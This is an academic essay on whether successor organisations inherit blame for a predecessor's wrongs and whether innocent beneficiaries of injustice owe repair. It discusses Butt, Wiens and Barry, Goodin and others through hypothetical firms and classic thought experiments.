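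Outsiders control an AI model's training completely, but they also often remake companies. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, describe a firm that has long put its workers' safety first. The firm is put under an administrator through no fault of its own, and the administrator changes how its production committee votes. The committee now decides separately whether to cut engineers' hours, delay maintenance and raise output. Each proposal gets a majority, though each member supports only two of the three, and workers die. In another case, the owners of an ethical clothing company sell their shares to the public without consulting the company, which acquires a duty to maximise profit and ends up using sweatshops.

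Collins and de Haan hold both companies responsible. The outsiders changed how the companies decided or what they aimed at, but left them room to decide how to respond. Organisations, unlike most people, should also expect interference and guard against it, for example by writing worker safety into their constitutions. Their argument concerns blame for what a company does after an imposed change, and leaves open whether the change removes blame for what the company did before.

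The clothing company also makes it unclear what counts as endogenous. Collins and de Haan treat the owners who sell as acting on the company from outside. If a sale of shares that transforms a company is therefore an imposed change, the owners of a guilty company could reduce its guilt by selling it. Collins's own definition can avoid this result, because it requires only that the resources in force permit the change, and a company's constitution normally permits its shares to change hands. On that reading, most takeovers leave the company's blame unchanged. This is surely the better reading for companies, but it means that a company may "endogenously" become something it never decided to be.

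Endorsement causes more trouble here than it did with states. Collins counts an organisation as endorsing something if it had the chance to change it and didn't, so that a state can't escape blame by never thinking about what it does. She also says that one should ask whether the organisation would change the thing if it could, and the two tests can give different answers. Suppose nobody has opened the complaints chapter of Birch's 400-page staff manual since Alder's day. Birch endorses the chapter under the first test, but not under the second if its board would delete the chapter on reading it. Any company could have opened its manual at any time, so the first test makes endorsement nearly automatic. A fairer rule would count inaction as endorsement only if the company had been given a reason to look, such as a letter from an injured customer, because leaving the chapter unchanged would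 then be a choice.

### Is the act still the successor's own?

An organisation can also change so much that it stops being a moral agent for a time. Suppose Alder had dismantled every channel for raising objections, sold the product while nothing in it could respond to moral reasons, and then rebuilt the channels. Niels de Haan argues in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity* (2023) that an organisation that disables itself in this way still becomes responsible for the wrong once it regains the capacity to respond to moral reasons.

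Lambrecht, in *Self-induced Moral Incapacity, Collective Responsibility, and Attributability*, thinks this answer is incomplete, because the changes that removed and restored the organisation's moral capacity may also have removed whatever made the act its own. His Attributability Proviso therefore requires both that the organisation has regained its moral capacity and that the relation that made the earlier act attributable to it has survived the changes. Without the second requirement, a company could still reply that the wrongs were those of a different agent that no longer exists. Lambrecht leaves open whether the relation is numerical identity or something like a shared psychology. He argues that even those who think people can be responsible for acts not their own need something to tie the later group to the earlier act.

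Descent could be that tie, and if it is, Collins can accept the proviso. But Lambrecht describes attributability as an action being one's own, and she says that Australia did not perform the invasion. This matters most for apology. The customers want Birch to say "we did this". On the descent view, it would be more accurate to say something like "we come from what did this", which a stranger could not truthfully say but which does not confess to the act.

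In the talk *Diachronic Group Responsibility*, Lambrecht (2025) proposed that a later group is responsible for an earlier group's act if the later group does something that commits it to being bound by the earlier group's actions. His examples are Germany, Canada and the banana company Chiquita, all of which have changed greatly. This Commitment Account handles imposed change much better than an account based on descent, since Germany could have bound itself to answer for the past whoever drafted its constitution. But the account needs to specify which acts commit a group. If only explicit acceptance does, a successor can avoid responsibility by keeping quiet. If honouring Alder's guarantees is enough, Birch may have bound itself without meaning to.

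### Debts that pass through a culture

*A troubled inheritance* (Garner and Godman, 2024) objects to any account that requires a continuous state. Jewish paramilitary groups committed crimes against Arabs before Israel existed, and the paper argues that it would be artificial to say Israelis have nothing to answer for from before the state's foundation in 1948. Few people would accept it if citizens of a future Palestinian state denied all responsibility for earlier crimes against Jews. The objection has less force against Collins's account than against most, because her stream can pass through a nation. But her account does require an organised agent behind the wrong, and that agent's resources must have grown into the state's. Garner and Godman point out that one of the groups, the Irgun, was not created by the Jewish community's emerging institutions.

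Garner and Godman look for the link between past and present groups in social learning, through which people pick up a language, habits, feelings and a story about who "we" are, mostly by imitation and play and without needing schools. They argue that an unbroken chain of this learning passes down a form of collective agency, along with its moral claims and debts. David Miller had argued that people who accept the benefits of their nation's past must accept its burdens. Garner and Godman reply that an exiled people may have inherited no benefits, yet still has a claim to its homeland. They find it inconsistent to rely on an identity to claim a right while denying that the same identity brings duties.

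They consider the objection that an inherited identity carries no debts by itself. They reply that something is wrong when a person says "I am a Palestinian" but denies that any rights or commitments follow, whereas a cyclist can deny that any follow from being a cyclist without confusion. This is good evidence of how people treat national identity, but weaker evidence that they are right to, since people have also treated disgrace as hereditary. The account also holds that a debt passes down the chain, not blame, so it supports a remedial duty better than it supports resentment.

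Newcomers at Birch learn from experienced colleagues, which is a kind of social learning, and Garner and Godman allow that their account may cover communities other than nations. But they think people commit themselves to the inheritance because they value it and because leaving is painful, whereas an employee can leave Birch with a month's notice. Their argument about consistency applies better to the company than to its staff. If Birch advertises Alder's long experience as its own, it would be inconsistent to say that Alder's record has nothing to do with it.

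## Why might profiting from someone else's wrong create a duty to repair it?

Cedar has none of Alder's name, staff or procedures, and nothing in it grew out of the firm that cheated the customers. But it does have 40 million of the money that the cheating brought in. According to the beneficiary pays principle, receiving benefits from an injustice, even involuntarily, can create a duty to repair it. This duty is remedial, so Cedar could owe the customers money without being to blame.

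### The neighbour's driveway

In 1973 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended universities that preferred women and black candidates when hiring staff. The burden of such a policy falls on the young white men who are rejected, and Thomson accepted that few of them had wronged anybody. But they had, she wrote, "profited from the wrongs the community did". Some may have got school places because schools kept others out. Even the rest had the advantage of growing up sure that they were full members of the community.

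Robert Fullinwider took Thomson to be relying on a general principle, "he who benefits from a wrong must help pay for the wrong". He rejected it, holding that only the person who commits a wrong has to pay for it. In his example, a woman's neighbour hires a firm to repave his driveway while she is on holiday, pays in advance and leaves the workers a note describing it. An enemy of the neighbour swaps the note for one describing the woman's driveway, and she comes home to find it newly paved. Fullinwider thinks that if the enemy has disappeared, it would be admirable for her to pay the neighbour, but she has no duty to, because she never chose the benefit. He allows that someone who knowingly and willingly takes the proceeds of a wrong may not be entirely innocent of it.

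Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), replies that the example is persuasive only because it allows two answers, that she pays the full price or nothing. Suppose the paving cost £500 and added nothing to the value of the house, but the woman likes it better than the old surface. She would have refused the work at £500 but accepted it at £200. If she now pays £500, she is £300 worse off by her own reckoning than if nobody had touched the note, which makes her a second victim of the enemy. If she pays £200, she is no worse off. So she owes at most £200, and the neighbour loses the other £300 unless the enemy is found.

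On Butt's view, then, a beneficiary never has to pay so much that she ends up worse off than if the wrong had not happened. Without this cap, someone who gained very little could owe a ruinous amount. The cap also means that Thomson's argument depends on a factual claim, that the men who lose out to preferential hiring are still better off than if nobody had discriminated in the past. The beneficiary may owe less than the cap, because the wrongdoer should normally pay first, and if he pays in full she may owe nothing.

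Only the woman knows what the driveway is worth to her, and if she says she preferred the old one, nobody can prove otherwise. Lawyers call this subjective devaluation. The legal scholar Peter Birks observed that people value the same service differently, but he thought hardly anyone who receives money can deny having gained. Butt concluded in 2007 that the principle was mostly a matter of individual conscience, although he expected benefits to companies and peoples to be easier to measure. Cedar received cash, so what it owes is capped at 40 million, which would leave the customers 60 million short.

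### The island

A cap makes the principle less alarming, but it doesn't explain why someone who benefited owes anything. Butt looks for an explanation in a story about four people, A, B, C and D, who live on a remote island, each on a quarter of the land behind high fences. Each needs 200 kilos a year of the single root crop they live on. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700. The others work five hours a day and grow 200 each. Then D, who wants to work less, secretly diverts the underground river away from B and C towards her own land. She gets the engineering wrong, and the water from her land and C's flows to B's instead. C and D harvest nothing, and D kills herself. B, who knew nothing about the diversion, digs up 400 kilos. C will die unless A or B gives her 200.

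| Kilos of crop | River left alone | River diverted | A feeds C | B feeds C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 700 | 500 | 700 |
| B | 200 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Butt uses the story to test David Miller's theory of who must relieve suffering. In 2001 Miller listed four links that can create this duty: having caused the suffering, being morally responsible for it, being able to relieve it, and belonging to the same community as the sufferer. He thought that no single link gives the right answer in every case, and that when they conflict we can only ask which seems stronger. On the island, D caused the harm and was to blame for it, but she is dead, and the islanders hardly know one another. That leaves only the ability to help, and A has 500 kilos to spare while B has 200. So under Miller's theory, A has the duty to feed C.

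Butt finds this hard to accept, because B's extra crop grew on the water that C lost. If B feeds C, all three survivors have what they would have had if D had left the river alone. If A feeds C instead, A ends up 200 kilos worse off than it would have been, and B 200 kilos better off, because of what D did. So Butt adds benefit as a fifth link. According to a thesis by Dzah, Miller himself had added it by 2007, when his list had six links.

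If we add links, we still need a way to rank them. Brooks had already objected in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that under Miller's theory, a state that caused another's deprivation might escape the duty to remedy it. Butt deals with this by presuming that the wrongdoer's duty comes first, but he allows exceptions, such as when a small wrong happens to bring a bystander an enormous gain.

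The island example is also a poor test of whether benefit creates a duty at all. The University of Oslo's research plan *Innocently Benefiting from Injustice* points out that victims in such examples are often so badly off that most theories would require someone to help them anyway. Because C is starving, the example can show at most whom to ask first. A also worked all day for her crop, while B was lucky. Suppose B's extra 200 kilos had come from a new spring on her land, unrelated to C's drought. Many people would probably still ask B before A. If so, they are reacting to B's windfall, and it hardly matters to them that C lost the water.

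### Condemning a wrong and keeping its fruits

Alder's customers don't need rescuing as C does, so Butt needs another reason to move their loss, and he finds it in what condemning an injustice involves. Applied to Cedar, his argument goes like this:

1. What Alder did was unjust, and any moral agent should condemn it.
2. It was wrong because of the harm it did, so condemning it means being averse to its lasting effects as well as to the act.
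3. Anyone averse to those effects must be willing to reverse them where possible, provided that this does not leave them worse off than if the wrong had not happened.
4. Cedar can reverse some of the effects by giving the 40 million to the customers, and would be no worse off than if Alder had never cheated anyone.
5. If Cedar refuses because it would rather keep the money, it is not really averse to the effects, and its condemnation is empty.
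6. So Cedar has a duty to hand over the money, unless somebody with a stronger duty repairs the loss.

Butt summarises the fifth step as "The refusal undermines the condemnation." He imagines an enemy who interferes with a couple's will, so their estate goes to a stranger instead of their child. The stranger tells the child how sorry she is and how much she wishes it had never happened, but keeps the estate. Janna Thompson had argued that people can be sorry that good things came to them through an injustice without wishing those things away. Butt agrees, but thinks people who feel this way should also give up whatever they can transfer.

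### Does the argument pick out beneficiaries?

Some people condemn a wrong, gain from it and don't seem to owe anything. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* mentions the news media, who seem entitled to keep what they gain from injustice. A newspaper that exposes a massacre may sell more copies, and its editor can sincerely condemn the massacre without sending the extra income to the survivors. Butt could answer that the newspaper earned the money by reporting, and that what it gained is not what the survivors lost. That is reasonable, but it means that condemnation alone does not settle who must pay.

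Another difficulty is that people can avoid inconsistency by not condemning the wrong. A Cedar director who thinks the customers got what they deserved can keep the money without contradicting themselves. Butt would surely be right to reply that the director should condemn the fraud, since being a moral agent means wanting justice to prevail. But then the director owes the money because of what Alder did, whatever the director believes about it. So the duty can't come from the inconsistency, though the inconsistency may be a sign that someone is failing in that duty.

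Lindstad, in *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?* (2019), asks whom the argument applies to. Someone who sincerely regrets a wrong should plausibly be willing to help the victim, and refusing looks worse the less the help would cost. But this applies to everyone who can afford to help, not only to those who benefited. On the island, C could turn to A for help, and in the Alder case the customers could turn to any billionaire.

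Lindstad argues that to single out beneficiaries, Butt has to say that condemning a wrong means wishing it had never happened, and so wishing for a world in which one never had the benefit. Lindstad replies that giving up the benefit doesn't bring that world about, because the wrong still happened. The rule would also cover too much. It would require a woman conceived through rape to wish that she had never been born, but she can condemn the rape without wishing that. Butt can say that he is asking people to give up only what they are able to hand over. But handing something over matters because it helps the victim, and money from a billionaire who gained nothing from the wrong would help just as much.

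Butt has a better reply in the proviso in step 3. If A gives C 200 kilos, D's crime leaves A with 200 kilos less than if D had left the river alone. B can give the same amount and be no worse off by that comparison. Likewise, a billionaire who pays the customers 40 million is 40 million poorer because of Alder, and Cedar isn't. So the argument does pick out beneficiaries, but only because it contains the cap. The cap needs its own defence, because B would be giving up the same 200 kilos as A, and it isn't clear why we should measure her sacrifice against a harvest that never took place.

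The natural answer, that B can't complain of losing a crop she would never have had without the wrong, would also justify taking her crop from the lucky spring, which she would never have had without the luck. Luck egalitarians, who think it unfair for anyone to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, would accept this and take from B in both cases. Butt would separate the two. He holds that a loss from injustice is more than bad luck, and that when one person gains from an unjust act and another suffers, this distorts a fair distribution. So his principle applies to B's crop from the diverted river but not to her crop from the spring. Luck egalitarians can reply that a lucky spring distorts a fair distribution just as much, and Butt then has to show why wrongdoing matters more than luck. Among later defenders, Duus-Otterström, in *Benefiting from Injustice and the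 Common-Source Problem*, argues that beneficiaries have an extra reason to help when their benefit shares a source with the victim's loss. Wiens and Barry (2016), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, argue that benefiting creates a duty only where keeping the benefit makes the harm persist.

Whether luck or wrongdoing explains the duty makes a practical difference. Suppose Cedar is a struggling hospital and Alder's customers are all rich. If the principle is about fair shares, Cedar can probably keep the money. If it is about correcting a wrong, as Butt believes, the customers' wealth doesn't matter, just as a thief must return a watch even if its owner has six others. *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) defends the fair-shares reading as the only tenable one, while Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, rejects the principle altogether.

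### Keeping the envelope

Butt's later paper, *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014), gives a better example. A woman pays a topiarist £1,000 to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock, but an enemy swaps the instructions and the topiarist cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour had written to the same topiarist to order the same peacock at the same price, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home, is delighted, and answers a knock at the door with £1,000 in an envelope for the topiarist. He finds the woman there, and she explains what happened and asks for the money.

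The unposted letter removes any doubt about what the peacock is worth to him, so the cap is the full £1,000. Replacing paving with hedge-cutting avoids an argument about who owns the materials. Some readers thought the letter was a kind of half-made contract, so Butt offers a version without it, in which the man thinks the peacock is his neighbour's and decides to order one himself if it costs less than £2,000. Even so, he reports that audiences are sharply divided, and some see no duty at all.

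His reply to them relies more on the man's choice at the door. The man didn't choose to receive the peacock, but he does choose to keep the envelope, and by keeping it he takes advantage of an injustice at the victim's expense. This improves on the argument from condemnation, because the complaint is now about how he treats his neighbour, not whether his beliefs are consistent. It also applies to the Cedar director who approves of the fraud. But taking advantage of someone is wrong only if it is unfair, and people who think the man may keep his money will deny that keeping it is unfair.

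Butt also suspects that many people who reject the duty are really objecting to enforcement. His title comes from David Hume, who went to court rather than pay for repairs that a contractor had made to his house without his consent. Hume warned that if he had to pay, tradesmen could go round Edinburgh repairing whatever they liked and sending out bills. Butt agrees that the law should not allow this, but says a duty can exist even if nobody may enforce it. He borrows a case from Jeffrie Murphy, in which a man lounging by a pool won't put down his drink to pull out a drowning child. Murphy thinks the man violates nobody's rights but that decent people should shun him. If we blame him, Butt argues, we must think he should have acted, whether or not anyone had the right to force him. He therefore offers the doubters a weaker principle, that people can deserve blame for failing to use benefits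 from a wrong to compensate its victims.

The pool case is good evidence that people can have duties they never chose, but it is no evidence about profit, because the man by the pool gained nothing from the child's fall. The hedge case is better evidence about profit. A millionaire down the road could spare £1,000 more easily than the man at the door, yet hardly anyone would blame the millionaire for not paying. People who blame the man at the door seem to be responding to his gain, though no explanation of why it should matter so much has yet satisfied everyone.

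Butt (2014) says that the beneficiary's duty arises when the wrongdoer can't put things right, for instance because they are dead or have no money, and that it is stronger if they did the wrong in order to benefit that person. He is also more hopeful about the law where large groups are concerned, because it is easier to show that a country grew richer from an injustice than that an individual values a particular benefit, such as a hedge.

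With Alder gone, Cedar meets the condition. It was innocent when it received the 40 million, but Butt thinks beneficiaries stay innocent only if they act reasonably promptly once it is clear that nobody else will pay. If Cedar learns where the money came from and expresses sympathy but doesn't pay for ten years, it may owe the customers something for the delay on top of the 40 million.

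## Which benefits create the duty, and how much is owed?

Cedar is an easy case because it received a large part of the money Alder made by cheating. Many others also gained from the fraud. Plumbers earned fees for repairing flooded kitchens, and rival manufacturers presumably picked up customers when Alder broke up. Hardly anyone thinks the plumbers should give their fees back.

Wiens and Barry compare two cases to find which benefits create a duty. In the first, Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, who knows nothing about the theft. Bill then disappears, leaving no assets to seize. Susan has to return the car or its value. In the second case, a terrorist's bomb badly injures several people. Bill retreats to a café to avoid the explosion and meets Susan there, and the two of them build an extremely lucrative business. They would have earned none of that money without the bomb, but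 it seems far-fetched that they owe the injured more than other rich people do.

### When keeping a benefit keeps the harm going

Wiens and Barry conclude that benefiting from a wrong never creates a duty by itself. An innocent beneficiary owes something to the victim if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains wrongful harm, meaning that it leaves the victim's justified claim unresolved. This can happen in two ways:

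1. The beneficiary holds a thing, or an amount of value, to which the victim has a claim.
2. The beneficiary gains through a practice or institution that violates the victim's claims on it. The practice must give the beneficiary an advantage that contravenes those claims, and the benefit must come through that advantage.

Susan is driving John's car, so she meets the first condition. The business partners hold nothing that the bomb's victims had, and no practice favoured them at the victims' expense, so they meet neither condition.

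Suppose instead that Bill sells the car and gives Susan the money, and John later gets full compensation from Bill. Wiens and Barry call this Theft and Recovery. Susan still has money from the theft, but she owes John nothing because he has been compensated. If the government had compensated John instead, she would still owe him nothing, but she might owe the government, which bore the loss. So if taxpayers compensated Alder's customers, Cedar might still owe the government.

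The second condition covers cases like No Promotion, in which senior members of a law firm create an environment that holds women back. No woman can claim a particular man's job, because nobody knows who would have won a fair contest. But the women had a claim to a fair contest, and the promoted men benefited from its absence. A man isn't released from the duty by showing that he would have won anyway. Likewise, if a third party's bribe wins a company a government contract, the company must at least be willing to bid again, however good its original bid was. If the law firm had paid for training courses only for men, a fresh evaluation would not be enough, since the men would by now be better qualified.

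The duty falls only on men who gained something material. When a university discriminates against women, every male applicant has an unfair advantage, but Wiens and Barry think the rejected men owe the women no more than other men do. The duty can also end while the gain continues. In the Court Order case, the women sue the law firm, which compensates them fully and reforms itself. The men keep their promotions but owe nothing further.

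In Forced Purchase, John needs a car after the theft and buys one that Susan has advertised. The theft brings Susan a buyer, but she receives nothing that John has a claim to, and the market rules wrong nobody. The plumbers are in the same position, as is Dogwood, which paid a fair price for Alder's factory and so gave up as much as it got.

### Following the money

If Susan sells John's car, John can claim the proceeds. Common lawyers call this tracing, which means identifying an asset that stands in for the one the owner lost. Following, by contrast, means keeping track of the original thing as it changes hands. Wiens and Barry take tracing quite far. In Unwanted Car, Bill keeps the stolen car and gives Susan his own old one. Susan's car never belonged to John, but they think he has a claim on it. If Bill had assets worth *B* before the theft and John's car is worth *J*, Bill afterwards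 has *B* + *J*, and John has a claim on *J* of the total. If John can't recover it from Bill, he can claim it from anyone who received part of that total without a prior right to it. Someone Bill repaid for an old debt had such a right and owes John nothing.

This could mean that Birch owes the customers something, even though its 30 million contains none of the gain from the faulty product. If Birch raised the money from its own investors, it still owes them nothing. But if Alder gave Birch the money out of savings from its honest years, Birch is like Susan with the old car. If we treat the 60 million that Alder gained as the value it took from the customers, they could claim 40 million from Cedar and 20 million from Birch. They could not recover the 20 million that Alder spent if it went on wages and bills, because workers and suppliers had a prior right to payment. The customers would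 still be 40 million short, because tracing covers only what passed to Alder.

If payments from honest savings were exempt, Alder could protect any friend it liked by choosing which bank account to pay them from. That is a reason to pursue those payments too, though doing so may seem harsh.

The recipient may meanwhile have relied on the gift when making decisions. The law calls this change of position, and it can reduce or remove a claim when repayment would leave an innocent recipient worse off than if they had never received the benefit. Wiens and Barry illustrate it with a new version of the driveway case. You have saved $2,000 to repave your driveway, and you come home to find it done, with a note saying that a friend paid for it as a gift. You spend your savings on a holiday. Then your neighbour explains that he paid for the work and that an enemy switched the house numbers.

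Wiens and Barry do not think your neighbour should bear the whole loss, even if paying $2,000 would cause you great hardship. One solution is for you to pay what the holiday would have been worth to you if you had already spent $2,000 on the driveway. If that is $600, paying it leaves you no worse off, by your own reckoning, than if you had paid for the driveway and stayed at home. This limit is like Butt's cap, but it also takes account of how you spent the money.

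Only innocent recipients can rely on change of position. Someone who suspects that something is wrong with a gift can't use the plans they made around it as a reason to keep it. If Cedar's directors wondered at the time why a manufacturer about to break up was giving away 40 million, spending the money quickly would not give Cedar this defence.

Some benefits can't be handed back. In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry imagine that you discover at fifty, while sorting out your father's estate, that he bribed an official to get you into Harvard. They think you should give up the cash equivalent of what the education was worth to you. If the letters you find only hint at a bribe, they suggest paying in proportion to the probability. For a benefit worth $100,000 with a 30% chance that it came from a bribe, you would pay $30,000. Everyone who follows this rule pays too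 much or too little, but the errors should roughly cancel out over many cases.

### Which claims count?

Wiens and Barry's account depends entirely on who has a claim to what, and they sometimes have to assume extra claims to reach a plausible verdict. In one example, Hank steals Wanda's car, she misses a job interview, and Brent, the only other candidate, gets the job. In one version Hank has never heard of Brent, while in the other he steals the car to get Brent the job, and many people think that in this second version Brent owes Wanda something. Yet Wanda had no right to the job, and the employer treated both candidates fairly, so neither condition seems to apply. Wiens and Barry reply that Wanda may have a general claim against everyone not to obstruct her in a fair hiring process. Brent would then owe her something in both versions, at least a new round of interviews.

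This saves the criterion but also stretches it. The second condition was about practices, and the wrong to Wanda was a single thief's act. The people in the bombing also had a claim against a single wrongdoer, so if such a claim is enough, we need to know why the two business partners owe them nothing. Goodin and Barry give a good answer for a similar case, which is that the partners' fortune is incidental to the wrong because nothing taken from the victims has passed to the partners. Brent, by contrast, has the job that Hank's theft kept Wanda from competing for. This explanation depends on what passed from one person to another and hardly needs the idea of sustaining harm.

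Alder's rivals are harder to judge. Wiens and Barry discuss a company that buys a competitor in a hostile takeover and closes it down, after which a third company gains market share. They do not say whether the third company owes anything to consumers or to the workers who lost their jobs. They think the answer depends on whether those people had a claim against the takeover, and that settling this would remove most of the disagreement.

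Lindstad's *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?* objects that the plausible version of the sustaining argument applies to everyone who could help. A billionaire who reads about Alder's customers and does nothing also leaves their claims unresolved. In the stolen car case, the obvious reply is that Susan has the car. But any 40 million would satisfy the customers' claims. Cedar's 40 million is special because the customers have a claim on it, and that claim already explains why Cedar should pay. The criterion sorts cases well, but it explains little beyond the claims we assume when we apply it.

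### Why pay the victim in particular?

Suppose Cedar agrees that it should not keep the money and gives all of it to a children's hospital. The customers would feel that it had paid the wrong people, and a good theory should explain why.

Robert Fullinwider and Norbert Anwander, who are sceptical of duties based on benefiting, think ordinary restitution explains the convincing cases. Susan owes John the car because it is his. This explains Susan's duty but does not cover No Promotion, where no woman owned a job. Restitution also has little to do with wrongdoing. As Goodin and Barry point out, if a delivery driver misreads a 1 as a 7 and leaves your neighbour's wine with you, you have to return it even though nobody did anything wrong.

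Carl Knight gives a luck egalitarian account of the duty, basing it on the beneficiary's good luck and the victim's bad luck. Wiens and Barry reply that this account would let Cedar give the money to anyone who has had bad luck. It would also treat Bill and Susan's meeting in the café as a gain to be shared like any other, so it can't distinguish their case from that of the stolen car.

*Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits* (Duus-Otterström, 2024) argues that benefiting from injustice differs morally from benefiting from luck. In its example, Andrew wants to impress Clare, so he spreads a false rumour that Betty's café has rats, and Betty's customers go to Clare's café instead. Dave's café does just as well because lightning has made a tree in his outdoor seating area unusually beautiful. It is hard to imagine Clare and Dave tossing a coin to decide who should help Betty,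 which suggests that Clare has the stronger duty. Duus-Otterström explains this by Andrew's plan, which succeeds as long as Clare keeps the extra income. Because Andrew benefited Clare by harming Betty, paying Betty defeats more of the plan than paying somebody else would.

A real case counts against this explanation. In 1993 Gunter Parche stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles during a match so that Steffi Graf could regain the number one ranking. Wiens and Barry find it implausible that Graf owed Seles more than the other players who gained from her absence did. Clare's case feels different, but perhaps only because Betty's customers are now sitting in Clare's café. If Andrew had started the rumour out of spite, without a thought for Clare, her reason to help Betty would seem about as strong. The wrongdoer's plan to benefit someone may add something to that person's duty, but it can't be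 the main reason for it. It also does little to explain why Cedar would owe Alder's customers anything, since Alder cheated them to make money for itself and, as far as anyone knows, had no thought of Cedar.

Duus-Otterström concedes that the case for giving up the benefit is stronger than the case for giving it to the victim. Robert Goodin has defended giving such gains to society's general pool of resources when there is no victim left to repay. Goodin and Barry add that the beneficiary's duty does not depend on the size of the victim's loss. Suppose ten people got into Harvard through bribes and only one applicant lost a place. Compensating that applicant might take a tenth of what the ten gained, but Goodin and Barry think each of the ten should still give up the whole benefit, because people who profit from a wrong should not owe less when more people do the same.

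The two approaches can require very different sums. If Alder's insurers had already repaid the customers in full after a lawsuit, Wiens and Barry would say that Cedar owes the customers nothing, though it might owe the insurers. Goodin and Barry would still want Cedar to give up its 40 million. Duus-Otterström suggests that when the victims are dead, the benefit could go where they would have sent it, such as to their dependants. This would give the customers' children a claim, but it would depend on what their parents would have done with the money.

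Couto (2018), in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability*, compares beneficiaries with people who cause harm without fault. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own feels specially connected to the death, and we would think less of a driver who shrugged it off. Someone who gains from a wrong is also causally connected to it, but by receiving its effects. Couto imagines terrorists who post cheques for 10,000 euros to ten random people if their attack succeeds. If you received one and met a victim, you would surely feel that you owed them at least an explanation for keeping the money.

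Couto also considers the argument that making a beneficiary pay is no more unfair than leaving the loss with the victim. She rejects it as a defence of the principle because it would equally support charging everyone born on the same day as the victim. The comparison with the lorry driver is more promising, but the bombing is a problem for it, because the two business partners also gained from a wrong and few people think they owe the injured an explanation. A causal connection is not enough, so Couto would have to add something like Goodin and Barry's distinction between essential and incidental benefits. She also says that the comparison supports giving up the benefit even when no victim can be found, so it fits Goodin's view better than the customers'.

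Restitution gives the clearest reason for paying the victim, and Wiens and Barry's criterion extends that reason to claims on institutions. For Cedar, restitution and the criterion give the same answer. *On corrective and distributive requirements* neither fully defends nor refutes the principle. It holds that the principle can be defended only as one of fair shares, and that this reading affects the sense in which beneficiaries owe repair to victims.

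### The sceptics

Huseby rejects the principle but thinks beneficiaries often should pay for reasons unrelated to the benefit, such as their wealth or luck. If two people are equally lucky and only one owes their luck to a wrong, it seems unfair to charge that person more. It seems just as unfair to help a victim whose loss enriched somebody before an equally needy victim whose loss enriched nobody.

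Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, reply that the fairness argument fails to identify whom the men in No Promotion owe. The men owe the women in the firm, but a theory of luck would let them give the money to any unlucky person. This fairly describes how most people see the case. But the men are also the women's colleagues, and perhaps colleagues should oppose discrimination at their own workplace whether or not they gain from it. A case between strangers, such as Susan and the car, avoids that complication, but restitution already gives the answer there.

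Knight also worries that the principle could excuse rich countries that have not gained from any injustice. Barry and Kirby reply with an example of two towns on a river. If toxins from the upstream town did not cause the illness downstream, the upstream town does not owe compensation as a polluter, but it may still have to help because it is much richer. They accept that several grounds for a duty can apply at once and that nobody has an exact formula for weighing them. Their reply is convincing, but it means the principle may add only a little to what other principles already require. Lindstad cites a study by Matthew Lindauer and Christian Barry suggesting that many people share the intuition that beneficiaries owe something, which makes the intuition harder to ignore but does not explain it.

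### A successor that the wrong brought into being

Suppose Alder broke up because news of the fault got out. Then Birch would not exist without the fraud, so it can't have benefited in the usual sense of being better off than it would otherwise have been. Simon Caney raises this problem about climate change. Without industrialisation, different people would have been born, so nobody alive today is better off than they would have been without it.

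Barry and Kirby reply that the comparison is not the only test of a benefit. Some white businesses in South Africa said they would have done better without apartheid. Even if they were right, they profited from an unjust regime, and it seems appropriate to ask them to repair some of the harm. Butt's own test may also fail to count them as beneficiaries, because it compares the actual world with one in which the same people existed, however improbably, and dealt justly with one another. These businesses might have done better in that world.

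Barry and Kirby therefore add another sense of benefiting, in which someone benefits by being caused to be in a good state. They borrow it from a debate about harm. If a couple conceive during a temporary infection and their child inherits a painful condition, the child is not worse off than it would have been, because if they had waited they would have had a different child. But we can still say they harmed it, because they caused it to be in pain. Likewise, bringing someone into existence can benefit them without making them better off.

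This is an odd thing to say of Birch, which does not enjoy existing, and we don't need to say it. As Barry and Kirby point out, people who owe their existence to an injustice often owe it further benefits as well, and it is hard to see why they could keep all of those. The useful question is which of Birch's assets came from the fraud, and we can answer it by tracing them, without imagining a world in which Birch was never founded.

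Butt's cap runs into difficulty here because it limits what a beneficiary pays by comparing its position with the one it would have had without the wrong. Suppose Alder had used the 40 million to create Cedar as a charitable foundation. If we count Cedar's position as zero in a world where it would not exist, the cap lets the customers take everything, and Cedar closes. We could never ask a person to give up their life on such grounds. Closing a foundation is much less serious, though its staff and the people who depend on it could reasonably plead change of position if they had planned their lives around it.

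The same dependence on a past wrong causes a problem for apologies, which Janna Thompson described in *The apology paradox* (2000). Apologising for something seems to involve wishing that it had not happened. But if we would not exist without an ancestor's injustice, and we are glad to be alive, we can't sincerely wish that. Thompson's solution is that we regret only how we came to exist, and would prefer a world in which we existed without the injustice. Butt's added demand that people give up what they can transfer still holds, because people can hand over assets that came with their existence even though they can't undo the existence itself.

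The paradox is less troublesome for a young organisation than for an old state. Birch's managers can sincerely wish that Alder had sold a sound product, because they would still be alive and would work somewhere else. Many citizens of a country founded by conquest would never have been born without the conquest.

But Thompson's regret is not quite the apology that Alder's customers want. It is regret about where one's good things came from, so Cedar could express it too. Bennett (2026), in *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice*, treats an apology as a way of marking the significance of one's own wrongdoing. In his account, the most basic effect of a wrong is to give the wrongdoer obligations of penitence, whether or not there is still a loss to compensate. If Birch has inherited Alder's blame, it could therefore owe the customers an apology even after somebody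 has repaid them.

### The organisation or its owners?

*Race, Equality, and the Burdens of History* discusses lawsuits that seek reparations for slavery from successor corporations. Such a claim treats the corporation as if it were a person and holds it liable rather than any human being. But people bear the cost of any money a company pays, and its current owners may not be the people who gained from slavery.

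Suppose Cedar is a company that paid 15 million of the gift to its shareholders as a dividend and kept 25 million. Tracing would let the customers claim 25 million from Cedar and the other 15 million from the shareholders, who gave nothing in return for it. One shareholder then sells her shares at a price that reflects the 25 million Cedar still holds. The buyer has paid for his part of that money, so he has gained nothing from Alder's fraud, but he will lose if Cedar pays the customers.

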